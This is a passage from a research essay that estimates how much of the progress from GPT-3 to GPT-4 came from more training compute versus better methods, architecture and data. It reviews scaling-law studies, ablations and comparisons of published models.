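To see how large the bias could be, Whitfill ran 1,000 simulations for each correlation, using the real dataset sizes and dates from the study by Ho and colleagues. The simulated methods improved at 45% a year, about half the rate in the original study. The fit gave only 16.5% a year when the correlation between data and developers' advantages was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. Whitfill had to assume how much developers differ, which affects the size of the bias, and warns against taking these figures too seriously.

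The effect on the division of the gain from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would still be considerable. At a rate of 45%, efficiency grows 3.6-fold over 34 months, and compute accounts for 77% of the gain. An analyst misled by the positive correlation would conclude that efficiency had grown 1.6-fold and attribute 90% of the gain to compute. With the negative correlation, those figures would be 14-fold and 62%.

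Whitfill offers one piece of evidence about which case applies. β is about 0.37 in experiments that keep the methods fixed, but Ho and colleagues estimated about 0.04. If the experimental value is right, Ho and colleagues underestimated the effect of data and overestimated the rate of progress in methods, both about ninefold. Methods would then have improved only about 1.35-fold between GPT-3 and GPT-4, and compute would account for 93% of the progress.

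Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, since the two values could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues had already noticed the gap and attributed it to the range of their data. Over the range of compute where most of their models lie, curves with very different exponents have similar slopes, so it is hard to tell from the fit which exponent is right. They also found that the missing irreducible loss could not explain the difference. Even so, Ho later wrote for Epoch AI that Whitfill's objection was potentially devastating for the original estimate.

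### Pairs of similar models

Comparing two models directly avoids the formula and its statistical problem, but the result depends on the peculiarities of the two training runs. GPT-3 is a good reference because OpenAI published its size, data and scores.

Two large open models from 2022, OPT-175B and BLOOM, used roughly as much compute as GPT-3, and neither was a clear improvement on it. If the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months, methods should have become about seven times as efficient in the two years between GPT-3 and OPT-175B, and a gain that large ought to be visible in test scores.

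OPT and BLOOM show that a model's date doesn't determine its efficiency. Teams with plenty of hardware could still train a model in 2022 that was no more efficient than one from 2020, as we would expect from Whitfill's objection. This doesn't mean that methods had stood still, because the OPT team set out to reproduce GPT-3, and the BLOOM team trained its model on many languages, which left less of its training for English.

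Meta did much better with LLaMA-13B, which it released in February 2023, a few weeks before GPT-4. The model has 13 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about a trillion tokens:

6 × 13 billion × 1 trillion ≈ 7.8 × 10²² FLOP

LLaMA-13B was trained with about a quarter of GPT-3's compute, yet Meta reported that it beat GPT-3 on most benchmarks. The efficiency gain was therefore at least fourfold in 33 months. This is one of the most useful comparisons for the question because it covers almost exactly the period between GPT-3 and GPT-4, and both are base models, so post-training plays no part. A gain of exactly fourfold would mean that compute accounted for 75% of the progress. Since LLaMA-13B was somewhat better than GPT-3, the true gain was larger and compute's share smaller. The comparison is also strong evidence against the extreme version of Whitfill's correction, in which methods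 improved only 1.35-fold.

A more recent pair keeps compute constant. In August 2025 OpenAI released two open models, the smaller of which was gpt-oss-20b. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss* model card, it is a mixture of experts with 20.9 billion parameters, of which 3.6 billion are active for any one token. The larger model took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, and the smaller one almost ten times fewer, according to the figures in *OpenAI's gpt-oss is already old news*. At 40% of the chip's peak of about 1,000 trillion operations per second, 210,000 hours comes to

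210,000 × 3,600 × 1,000 trillion × 0.4 ≈ 3 × 10²³ FLOP

This is almost the same as GPT-3's training compute, but gpt-oss-20b scores far higher on MMLU. Epoch AI used the relationship between compute and MMLU scores in other GPT models to estimate how much compute the old methods would have needed to reach the same score, and found an improvement of a factor of 2 to 5 a year.

If methods had improved at that rate between GPT-3 and GPT-4, they would have contributed a gain of a factor of 7 to 95, and compute's share would have been 68% at the low end of that range and 48% at the high end. But nearly half of the five years between GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b came after GPT-4, and gpt-oss-20b benefited from kinds of post-training that did not exist in 2023. A small model can also learn from text written by a larger one, and because the usual accounting leaves out the larger model's compute, the small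 model looks more efficient than the whole process was.

Developers' recipes also differ a good deal at any one time. The online post *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* compares three families of models: DeepMind's Gopher from 2021, and Cerebras-GPT and Pythia from 2023. Each family uses one recipe at several sizes, which shows how much compute that recipe needs to reach a given score. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending for a short passage, the compute Gopher needed differed from what the other two needed by a factor of more than ten. If recipes only two years apart can differ that much, the gap between a matched pair of models reflects differences between the two developers as much as change over time.

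### Estimates from test scores

Two studies have used test scores instead of perplexity. Test scores are closer to what people usually mean by the gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4, but most of the studies' data comes from after GPT-4.

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analysed 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. The test was MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. They adjusted each score for guessing and converted it to log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers, because scores flatten out near 0% and 100%. They then fitted a regression:

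log-odds of the score = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period + developer + remainder

Ten times as much compute adds 0.79, enough to raise a score of 50% to 69%. The period term measures what all developers gained over time, and the developer term measures how much better or worse a company does than others at the same compute. The remainder covers all other differences between models, such as fine-tuning.

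The study divides time into three periods. At the same compute, models from the last period (July 2024 to March 2025) score 0.69 higher in log-odds than models from the first (October 2022 to September 2023). Dividing 0.69 by 0.79 and raising 10 to that power gives 7.5, so shared progress multiplied effective compute by 7.5. The midpoints of the two periods are about 19 months apart, which gives a halving time of nearly seven months. That is close to the figure from perplexity, even though the study used different models and a different kind of test. Oddly, the middle period's effect is already 0.70, so the last period added nothing.

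Compute matters most at the frontier. Mertens and colleagues found that it accounts for 77% of the score of the best model in the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, and 88% of the score of the best model in the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Those percentages describe the two scores, and the gain between them divides differently. The adjusted score rose from 30.2% to 84.6%, or 2.5 in log-odds:

| Source of the change | Change in log-odds |
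|---|---|
| More compute (about 5,000-fold) | +2.9 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 |
| Developer's own methods | +0.3 |
| Remainder | −1.3 |

On these figures, compute alone would have raised the score by more than it rose. But the choice of starting point inflates compute's contribution. The calculation starts from Llama 2 70B, the best model in the sample for the first period, although OpenAI had already released GPT-4, which used about 26 times as much compute. Compute increased about 190-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, which would add 1.8 to the score instead of 2.9.

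The compute figure for GPT-4.5 is also an outside estimate, from a website that tracks AI models. When Mertens and colleagues removed the models whose compute figures came from that website, the best remaining model was the Chinese model DeepSeek V3. Without those models, more compute added 1.5 and shared progress added 0.7. Compute is still the larger cause, but only by about two to one.

The study covers little of the period between GPT-3 and GPT-4. Its sample spans ten quarters, only the first of which falls before 2023, so it leaves out GPT-3 itself. Mertens and colleagues started there because earlier quarters had too few releases, and they don't report how many models that first quarter contains. The study is more useful as evidence for Whitfill's argument. At equal compute, the most efficient developer was about 61 times as efficient as the small developers that served as the baseline.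 Within the major companies, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th, after allowing for the date and the developer. Both differences are much larger than the 7.5-fold gain from time.

Few tests last long enough to compare old models with new ones. To get around this, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability number for each model. They estimated the effect of compute by comparing models only within the same family (LLaMA, LLaMA 2 or LLaMA 3.1), where Meta had trained several sizes with one recipe. This avoids part of the selection problem, because the estimate doesn't rely on comparing developers with different methods.

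Their central estimate is that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year, but it depends heavily on which model family is used to estimate the effect of compute. The yearly factor is 5 with LLaMA, 4 with LLaMA 2 and 20 with LLaMA 3.1, and the full range is 1 to 50. Among models with the best methods for their date, whatever their size, the central estimate is 9. At a sixfold yearly rate, efficiency would have improved about 160-fold between GPT-3 and GPT-4, and compute would account for 45% of the progress. At a fourfold rate, compute's share would be 52%. The scores include the effects of post-training, which partly explains why these rates are higher than those from perplexity. The data also include the reasoning models of 2024 and 2025, which may have improved faster than models did before GPT-4.

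Some later estimates are higher still. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation concerned with the risks of AI, published *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which tracks the models that reach each capability level with the least compute so far. Its rate describes how quickly the compute needed to reproduce an existing capability falls, and reproducing a capability is usually easier than reaching it first. GPT-4 was at the frontier, so this rate doesn't apply to it. Over the 34 months between GPT-3 and GPT-4, the rate would amount to a gain of about 100,000×, and the comparison between GPT-3 and LLaMA-13B doesn't support a gain that large.

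### Informal tallies

Besiroglu, a lead author on the 2024 perplexity study, informally attributed perhaps two-thirds of the gains from 2014 to 2023 to compute, and the rest to algorithms, better data and a better understanding of scaling. This tally assumes that compute doubled every five or six months and the efficiency of methods about every eight. Those rates give compute between 57% and 62% of the credit, so two-thirds is a generous rounding. The tally also relies on the same estimate as the table of halving times, so it can't confirm that estimate.

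Aschenbrenner (2024), in *From GPT-4 to AGI*, estimated that effective compute grew by 4.5 to 6 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) from GPT-2 to GPT-4. *Summary of Situational Awareness*, a digest of the same series of essays, attributes 3.3 to 4 orders of magnitude to training compute, which rose from about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP to between 8 × 10²⁴ and 4 × 10²⁵, and another 1 to 2 to better algorithms. Compute's share is then between 62% and 80%. However, these estimates include the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-3, which accounts for much of the growth in compute and falls outside the present question.

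For a shorter period, the yearly rates are more useful. Aschenbrenner estimates that compute and algorithms each improved by about half an order of magnitude a year, which would mean they contributed equally. That rate gives a factor of 26 over 34 months, but compute actually grew 67-fold, so its share of the combined gain would be 56%, measured in orders of magnitude. Most of the evidence for the algorithmic rate comes from image classification between 2012 and 2021, because researchers had better data there than for language models.

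Neither calculation includes post-training. Aschenbrenner counts it separately as "unhobbling", his term for techniques such as RLHF that let a model use abilities it already has. Besiroglu guessed that compute and methods contributed about equally if these techniques are included and progress is measured by performance on useful tasks instead of loss.

The arithmetic supports that guess if the gain from post-training was moderate. With a halving time of 8.4 months, compute's share is 60% before counting post-training. It falls to 55% if post-training was worth another factor of 2, and to 49% if it was worth a factor of 5. Besiroglu mentions estimates of between 2 and 50 for individual techniques, varying greatly with the technique and the task. At 50, the share would be under 40%.

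## Experiments on architecture and on the balance of model size and data

Experiments can isolate the effect of a method. Researchers change one part of the training recipe, keep the rest the same and measure how much compute the change saves. Comparisons of published models can't separate better methods from the other differences between developers. The best-tested gain after GPT-3 came from training smaller models on more text, which would have cut the compute needed to match GPT-3 to about a third. Most changes to the network itself reduced compute by less than a factor of 2. The switch to the Transformer saved far more, but it happened before GPT-3.

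### How to divide the compute

Training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens, so a developer with a fixed budget has to choose between a larger model and more text. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) proposed a split that most developers used for the next two years. They trained Transformers with up to 1.5 billion parameters at OpenAI, fitted power laws to the loss, and concluded that the best number of parameters grows as C^0.73 and the best number of tokens as C^0.27, where C is compute. By this result, a developer with ten times the compute should train a model more than five times larger on less than twice as much text.

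After GPT-3, developers built larger models without training them on more data. DeepMind trained Gopher, which has 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens, the same number as GPT-3. In 2021 Microsoft and Nvidia built Megatron-Turing NLG, which has 530 billion parameters, but trained it on only 270 billion tokens.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, reopened the question at DeepMind. They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to over 400 billion tokens, and estimated the best balance in three ways:

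- They trained each size of model for four different lengths of time and, for every amount of compute, picked out the model with the lowest loss.
- They fixed the compute at nine levels and trained models of many sizes at each one. Plotted against size, the loss forms a valley, and the bottom of the valley is the best size.
- They fitted the formula that Ho and colleagues later adapted to measure progress over time, and calculated where the loss is lowest.

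"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" (Hoffmann et al., 2022) estimated in three ways how the best model size and amount of training data grow with training compute, C. The best number of parameters grew as C^0.50, C^0.49 and C^0.46, and the best number of training tokens as C^0.50, C^0.51 and C^0.54. Model size and data should therefore grow at about the same rate. With ten times the compute, a model should be about three times larger and trained on about three times as much text.

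Hoffmann and colleagues attribute part of the earlier error to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step adjusts the parameters and which developers usually lower as training goes on. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule for every model and took losses from partway through training as the results of shorter runs. A model stopped early in a long schedule does worse than one whose schedule was planned to end there, so short runs looked worse than they are. This made long training seem more valuable at small budgets, so the best model size appeared to grow faster with compute than it does. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, cite later work that adds two more causes. Kaplan and colleagues used small models, and they left the embedding, the table that turns tokens into numbers, out of the parameter count.

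Hoffmann and colleagues then tested their law at full scale by training a model, Chinchilla, with the same compute as Gopher but a quarter of the parameters.

| | GPT-3 | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 175 billion | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Tokens per parameter | 1.7 | 1.1 | 20 |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 3.1 × 10²³ | 5.8 × 10²³ | 5.8 × 10²³ |
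| MMLU | 43.9% | 60.0% | 67.6% |
| HellaSwag | 78.9% | 79.2% | 80.8% |
| BIG-bench (62 varied tasks) | not given | 54.4% | 65.1% |

Chinchilla beat Gopher on 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects and lost on four. The comparison doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of model size and data, because Chinchilla also had a better optimiser (the rule for adjusting parameters), a slightly different tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) and a different mix of text from the same collection. Hoffmann and colleagues also had only this one pair of models at large scale. But none of the other changes was large, and the law had predicted the result.

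Chinchilla scored 23.7 points higher than GPT-3 on MMLU with 1.8 times as much compute. That is more than half of the 42.5-point gain from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and converting the scores to log-odds and allowing for guessing gives about the same fraction. The new balance of model size and data explains the 7.6 points between Gopher and Chinchilla. Most of Gopher's 16-point lead over GPT-3 must have come from other differences, such as the training data, because Gopher had even fewer tokens per parameter than GPT-3.

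### How far GPT-3 was from the best balance

OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 1.7 tokens per parameter, and the new law recommends about 20, so GPT-3 was off by a factor of about 12. The formula from the third method shows what this cost. With the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted, it is

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of tokens and 1.69 the irreducible loss. This table compares GPT-3 with a better-balanced model that uses the same compute:

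| | GPT-3 | Same compute, better balance |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 175 billion | 50 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.05 trillion |
| Loss due to limited size | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Loss due to limited data | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| Total avoidable loss | 0.31 | 0.27 |

About four-fifths of GPT-3's avoidable loss came from training on too little text, and a larger model could have reduced only the other fifth. By the same formula, a well-balanced model would have matched GPT-3's loss with about 1.05 × 10²³ FLOP, a third of what OpenAI used. Other researchers have refitted the formula and got somewhat different constants, so the factor of 3 is approximate.

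In an appendix to their study of published models, Ho and colleagues calculated, for a range of compute budgets, how much less compute is needed under the new law to match the best loss under the old one. The reduction was 1.75-fold for a model the size of GPT-2 and fourfold for one the size of PaLM, so they estimated it at two- to fourfold for the largest models of the time. A factor of 3 for GPT-3 is in the middle of that range.

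Gundlach and colleagues derive a larger saving because they assume that developers followed the old advice exactly. Their formula gives a factor of 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP and about 11 at GPT-3's compute. At GPT-3's compute, the old advice would have meant about 500 billion parameters and only 100 billion tokens, a much worse balance than OpenAI chose.

The saving grows with compute, so it is larger at the scale of GPT-4 than at the scale of GPT-3. If OpenAI had followed Kaplan's exponents from GPT-3 to GPT-4's compute, it would have trained a model with 3.8 trillion parameters on 930 billion tokens. According to the formula, a well-balanced model would have done as well with a twelfth of that compute. If balance were the only change in method between the two models, compute's share of the gain would be 79% with the factor of 3 and 63% with the factor of 12.

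OpenAI doesn't seem to have followed the old advice. If the leaked figures are right, GPT-4 saw 43 times as many tokens as GPT-3.

### Changes to the network

The halving time that Ho and colleagues estimated implies that methods became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2014 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out which inventions produced this gain. They used ablations, replacing one part of a modern recipe with its older counterpart and measuring how much more compute the model needed to reach a given loss. They tested a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters and set the target loss at 5.3. A model with that loss is very weak, about as uncertain as if it were choosing at random among 200 tokens.

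The largest gain, 1.87-fold, came from applying normalisation before each layer's calculations instead of after them. Normalisation rescales the numbers inside the network to keep training stable. A simpler form of it gave only a 1.09-fold gain. AdamW, a modern optimiser, gave a 1.67-fold gain over simple gradient descent. Rotary encoding, which marks the order of tokens by rotating the numbers that represent them, gave a 1.44-fold gain, and a newer activation function (the simple non-linear step in each layer) gave 1.17-fold. The choice of learning-rate schedule made less than 5% difference.

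These gains don't multiply. When Gundlach and colleagues reverted four components at once (activation, normalisation, position encoding and learning-rate schedule), the model needed 1.33 times as much compute, whereas multiplying the separate results gives 3.55. They also found that the full modern Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the kind of network it replaced, not the 21.7 times obtained by multiplying the individual gains. Their explanation is that the parts of a modern recipe suit one another, so swapping in one old part does more damage than that part did alongside other old parts.

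Even the joint figures depend on the analysis. Fitting curves to models of many sizes gives 1.33, while comparing individual training runs gives 2.7. For the comparison with the LSTM, the fitted curves give 7.9 and the individual runs give 5.9.

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, estimated the gains from single components in two ways. They calculated them from published results, then tested most of the components themselves on models with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. In this table, a number below 1 means that the change made training less efficient:

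| Component | From published results | 50 million parameters | 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer instead of older networks | 20–50 | not tested | not tested |
| Mixture of experts | 7–11 | not tested | not tested |
| Sparse attention (each token draws on only some earlier tokens) | 4.8–7 | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Multi-query attention (makes generating text cheaper) | 1 | 0.67 | 0.93 |
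| Rotary encoding | 1.7 | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Layer normalisation | 1.67 | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| FlashAttention (suits the calculation to the chip's memory) | 1 | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| Last three together | not given | 3.48 | 1.80 |

Sanderson and colleagues divide the components into compute-dependent ones, which help mainly at large scale, and compute-independent ones, which help at every scale. Their results fit this division only loosely. The three compute-independent components gave a combined gain of 3.48 on the small model but only 1.80 on one about twice the size, so we can't assume the gain would still be 1.80 on a model the size of GPT-4. The two compute-dependent ones improved with size but never beat the baseline. The data also contain an inconsistency, because sparse attention and multi-query attention both ended with a lower loss than the baseline on the larger model, which should have put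 their gains above 1.

The estimates from published results are also rough. The 1.7 for rotary encoding comes from comparing two models with similar scores, one with 65 million parameters and one with 110 million, so it includes the effects of any other differences between them.

Several of these components can't explain progress after GPT-3, which already had the Transformer, layer normalisation and a form of sparse attention. FlashAttention came later and made training 1.3 to 1.5 times faster in the experiments, but it doesn't reduce the number of operations. An analyst who counts FLOP would therefore record the speedup as higher utilisation, and so as more compute.

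### Why the Transformer's lead grows with scale

Small gains of this kind can't add up to a factor of 22,000. Gundlach and colleagues suspected that some methods gain more as compute grows, so they trained Transformers and LSTMs at many sizes, from 1.6 million parameters to about 29 million for the Transformers and 20 million for the LSTMs. In each case the avoidable loss fell as a power of compute:

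Transformer: avoidable loss ∝ C^−0.093

LSTM: avoidable loss ∝ C^−0.067

The Transformer's loss falls faster, so its lead widens from 7.9-fold at an avoidable loss of 3.4 to 29-fold at 2.5. A Transformer with the four older components had an exponent of −0.089, almost the same as the modern Transformer's, so replacing those components gives roughly the same gain at any size. Changing the optimiser also made little difference to the exponent.

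Gundlach and colleagues then extended the curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their estimate for a typical notable model of 2023:

| Source | Efficiency gain | Share on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Better balance of size and data | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else, including mixture of experts | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 | 100% |

The Transformer and the new balance of model size and data account for 88% of the total. That total still falls short of 22,000 by a factor of 6.5. Gundlach and colleagues attribute the gap to better data, better tokenizers, inventions they didn't test and errors in their own curves.

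The extrapolation is the weakest part of the study. The final experiments took three days on eight V100 chips, while OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 10,000 of the same chips for about 15 days. Epoch AI points out that the runs used between 10¹³ and 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷. An earlier version of the study extended the results as far as 10²³ FLOP, about 100,000 times the compute of the largest Transformer run. A small error in an exponent becomes a large error over that distance. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, keeping the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. The Transformer and the new balance of model size and data still accounted for most of it.

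The LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage because researchers had spent years learning how to scale Transformers and had hardly tried with LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues admit that better settings could narrow the gap. But they used passages of only 128 tokens, and longer ones would probably have widened it, since Kaplan and colleagues had found that LSTMs match Transformers on the first tokens of a passage but fall behind on later ones.

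Epoch AI also objects that the study leaves out post-training and relies on published estimates for data. In the current version, Gundlach and colleagues put the gain from data at no more than threefold and leave it out of their total of 3,360 because it is so uncertain. The total therefore measures progress in architecture and in balancing model size and data, which is only part of what changed between GPT-3 and GPT-4.

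### Progress compared with what?

If a method's lead grows with compute, the measured speed of progress depends on which older model analysts compare it with. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers that differ only in training compute, which increases with each model. Compared with LSTMs, the models become about 63% more efficient every year, because the Transformer's lead keeps growing. It is equally correct to say that they make no progress compared with a dense Transformer, because they are always twice as efficient as it is.

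Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, uses this to reinterpret the eight-month halving time. If researchers switched to the Transformer in 2018 and then only added compute until 2025, and the Transformer's lead grew tenfold over those years, Ho and colleagues' method would show a tenfold improvement in algorithms, although nobody had improved them since the switch. Byrnes concludes that the eight-month figure mostly reflects this one change of architecture and, to a lesser extent, the correction of Kaplan's balance between model size and data.

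The numbers are at least compatible with this. Ho and colleagues estimated that the Transformer was worth a factor of about 7, and their formula makes that factor almost the same at every scale. If the Transformer was really worth a factor of 352 at the scale of 2023, most of the remaining factor of 50 must appear in their fit as progress over time. That factor of 50 is nearly 40% of the 22,000-fold gain on a logarithmic scale. With the original factor of 7 and the 3.7 from the new balance of model size and data, the two changes would explain about 70% of the gain.

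Two results from Ho and colleagues seem to count against Byrnes, but only weakly. They found no slowdown after 2018, when the switch to Transformers was over, but the result would be the same if the Transformers' lead over older networks kept growing with compute. They also repeated the fit without any Transformers and got a halving time of 8.8 months, which suggests that older networks were improving just as fast. But this fit used only about half of the data, and its uncertainty interval is so wide that it includes no progress at all.

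*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, calculates how much efficiency would have improved without more compute. It uses the earlier version of the MIT study, which estimated a 21,400-fold gain from 2017 to 2025. If every model had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, the gain would have been only 155-fold, and efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months instead of every 7. Nearly all of that smaller gain came from the switch to the Transformer.

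GPT-3 was already a Transformer, so the Transformer's growing lead over LSTMs adds nothing to the gain between GPT-3 and GPT-4. Without the Transformer's factor of 352, the total that Gundlach and colleagues estimate falls from 3,360 to about 10. Even this remaining factor covers all the years since 2017, and it includes some smaller changes, such as the modern learning-rate schedule, that GPT-3 already used.

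### Mixtures of experts

GPT-3 was a dense model, and GPT-4 was a mixture of experts, if the leak is right. This may be the largest architectural change between them, and researchers' estimates of its value differ by a factor of ten.

Gundlach and colleagues reviewed published comparisons and concluded that a mixture of experts saves at most half of the training compute, a gain of at most 2. Sanderson and colleagues estimate a gain of 7 to 11. The 7 comes from Google's Switch Transformer, which reached the same quality as a dense model seven times faster with the same number of operations per token. The evidence for 11 is much weaker, since it compares the chip-hours of two models from different companies, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1, which differ in many other ways. Sanderson and colleagues also mention a smaller gain of 2.5, from a Chinese mixture-of-experts model that matched Meta's Llama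 2 7B with 40% of the compute.

Forethought cites two later studies of mixture-of-experts models, which found a 7-fold gain at 10²² FLOP and a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰ FLOP. In both, the gain grew with compute. But Hoffmann and colleagues cite an earlier study in which the gain shrank as models grew. That study trained every model on the same number of tokens, so it may have underestimated the gain. The 20-fold gain comes from a later design with many small experts, while GPT-4 apparently had 16 large ones, so a gain between 2-fold and 7-fold seems more likely.

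### What is left for 2020 to 2023

These experiments give a rough estimate of how much better balance and architecture added after GPT-3:

| Change since GPT-3 | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Balance of size and data | 3 | 12 |
| Mixture of experts | 2 | 7 |
| Smaller changes to the network | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| All three multiplied | 8 | 230 |
| Compute's share of the combined gain | 67% | 44% |

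The low estimate is better supported. Multiplying separate gains usually overstates the total, and the three numbers multiplied in the high column are already generous. The factor of 12 also assumes that OpenAI would have kept following advice from 2020 even at a scale where doing so wasted more than nine-tenths of the compute, but the company could have noticed the problem without DeepMind's help.

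LLaMA-13B is an independent check because it combined the new balance with the smaller changes to the network but wasn't a mixture of experts. Meta trained it with a quarter of GPT-3's compute. According to the formula, better balance would have cut the compute needed to match GPT-3 to a third, so the other changes needed to add a factor of only about 1.3, which is what Gundlach and colleagues measured when they tested the smaller changes together. LLaMA-13B was somewhat better than GPT-3, so better training data may also have helped.

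Byrnes estimates that changes to the core learning algorithm since 2018, apart from the Transformer and the new balance of model size and data, contributed less than a factor of 10, or about 30% a year. That rate gives a factor of 2.1 over the 34 months between GPT-3 and GPT-4. Including the factor of 3 for balance brings the total to about 6 and puts compute's share of the progress at 70%. Byrnes acknowledges having no experience training language models, and raised the estimate from 3–5 to 10 after comments from readers. The estimate leaves out data, post-training and methods that let models read longer passages.

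Data may be the largest of these omissions. Byrnes tests the estimate on nanochat, a small open model that matches GPT-2 on a set of knowledge and reasoning tasks. Nanochat costs about $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. The cost therefore fell 600-fold in seven years, halving every nine months, which is close to the famous figure. Byrnes guesses that cheaper hardware contributed a factor of 6, better learning algorithms 5 and more efficient use of the chips 2.5. The remaining factor of 8, the largest, is attributed to better training data, because nanochat learned from carefully selected educational text and GPT-2 from web pages that Reddit users had linked to.

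## Experiments on training data

Better training data may have cut the compute needed to reach a given test score by about two-thirds between GPT-3 and GPT-4. This estimate assumes that the gains from data in those years matched the average for 2019 to 2025, which researchers measured by training small models on public datasets. In their experiments, better data brought a larger gain than all the changes to the network and its optimiser combined. OpenAI has disclosed very little about GPT-4's training data, so outsiders can't check the estimate directly.

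### What the two models learned from

Brown and colleagues published the mixture of text that OpenAI used for GPT-3:

| Source | Share of training | Tokens collected | Times the model read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, filtered | 60% | 410 billion | 0.44 |
| WebText2 | 22% | 19 billion | 2.9 |
| Books1 | 8% | 12 billion | 1.9 |
| Books2 | 8% | 55 billion | 0.43 |
| English Wikipedia | 3% | 3 billion | 3.4 |

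Common Crawl is a public archive of web pages. OpenAI took 45 terabytes of text from it and kept the pages most similar to a set of good reference texts, which left 570 gigabytes. It also removed near-duplicate documents. WebText2 contains pages linked in Reddit posts with a score of at least 3, according to Kaplan and colleagues. Books1 and Books2 are collections of books from the internet that OpenAI has never released, according to *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023).

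OpenAI sampled the better sources more often when training GPT-3. WebText2 was 4% of the collected text but 22% of the training mixture. OpenAI was already filtering, removing duplicates and weighting its sources in 2020, so later gains came from doing these things better. The mixture had no source devoted to programming or mathematics.

OpenAI published no such table for GPT-4. *Dolma* (2024), a paper about an open training corpus, collects what OpenAI's report on the model disclosed about its data. Most of the text was in English and dated from before September 2021, and OpenAI removed sexual content with word lists and classifiers. The report doesn't give the size of the corpus, the quality filters or the method for removing duplicates.

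OpenAI disclosed that it added some of the training problems from GSM-8K, a set of grade-school mathematics questions, to GPT-4's pre-training data. GPT-4 then solved 92.0% of the GSM-8K test questions, compared with 57.1% for GPT-3.5. Some of that gain may come from training on similar problems. OpenAI left another test, BIG-bench, out of the results because parts of it had accidentally got into the training data.

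Leaks give a few more details about GPT-4's training data. The 13 trillion tokens in the SemiAnalysis report included text and code, and some came from the data-labelling company Scale AI, according to *ChatGPT as the Marketplace of Ideas* (2024). In April 2024 the New York Times reported that OpenAI had transcribed more than a million hours of YouTube videos for GPT-4, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Reportedly Transcribed 1 Million Hours of YouTube Videos to Train GPT-4*. ITC.ua's *OpenAI transcribed over a million hours of YouTube videos for GPT-4 training* adds that OpenAI had run out of useful data in 2021, after using sources such as GitHub code, records of chess moves and school material from the study site Quizlet.

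At 150 words a minute, the million hours of YouTube transcripts come to 9 billion words, or about 12 billion tokens, which is less than 0.1% of the 13 trillion total. GPT-4 may have learned things from them that it couldn't learn from web pages, but they account for almost none of the growth in the amount of training data.

Tokenizers also give indirect evidence about code in the training data. A tokenizer's vocabulary is built by repeatedly merging the most frequent pair of neighbouring pieces in a sample of text, so the order of the merges depends on the kinds of text in the sample. *Data Mixture Inference* (2024) uses this to estimate that code made up 0.7% of the sample for GPT-2's tokenizer, which GPT-3 also used, and 62.6% for GPT-3.5's, which GPT-4 shares. Developers can choose a different mixture for the tokenizer than for the model, so 62.6% is a poor estimate of the share of code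 in GPT-4's training data. But the change is so large that OpenAI must have cared far more about code by then than it did in 2020.

### How developers improve their data

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) distinguishes between the quantity, quality and coverage of data. Increasing quantity means adding text of a kind the developer already has. Higher quality means text that teaches the same skills better, and wider coverage means text about skills that were missing from the data.

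The simplest way to get more text is to collect more of the web. For GPT-3, OpenAI used 41 monthly Common Crawl snapshots from 2016 to 2019. RefinedWeb, a later public corpus, was built from every snapshot from 2008 to June 2023. It has about 5 trillion tokens after filtering and removing duplicates, 12 times as many as OpenAI got from Common Crawl for GPT-3. That is well under half of GPT-4's reported 13 trillion, so OpenAI must have used many other sources or trained on some text more than once.

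Removing duplicates saves compute, because training takes as many operations on the tenth copy of a page as on the first, and the model learns less from it. It also helps keep test questions out of the training data. Brown and colleagues tried to remove test questions from GPT-3's training data, but a bug left some in and they couldn't afford to train the model again.

Quality filters have become much more selective. Some earlier filters relied on the score of a Reddit post linking to a page, a crude sign that somebody found the page worthwhile. More recent filters use a small model to score each page, and for some corpora that model is trained to predict which pages will improve a language model's test results.

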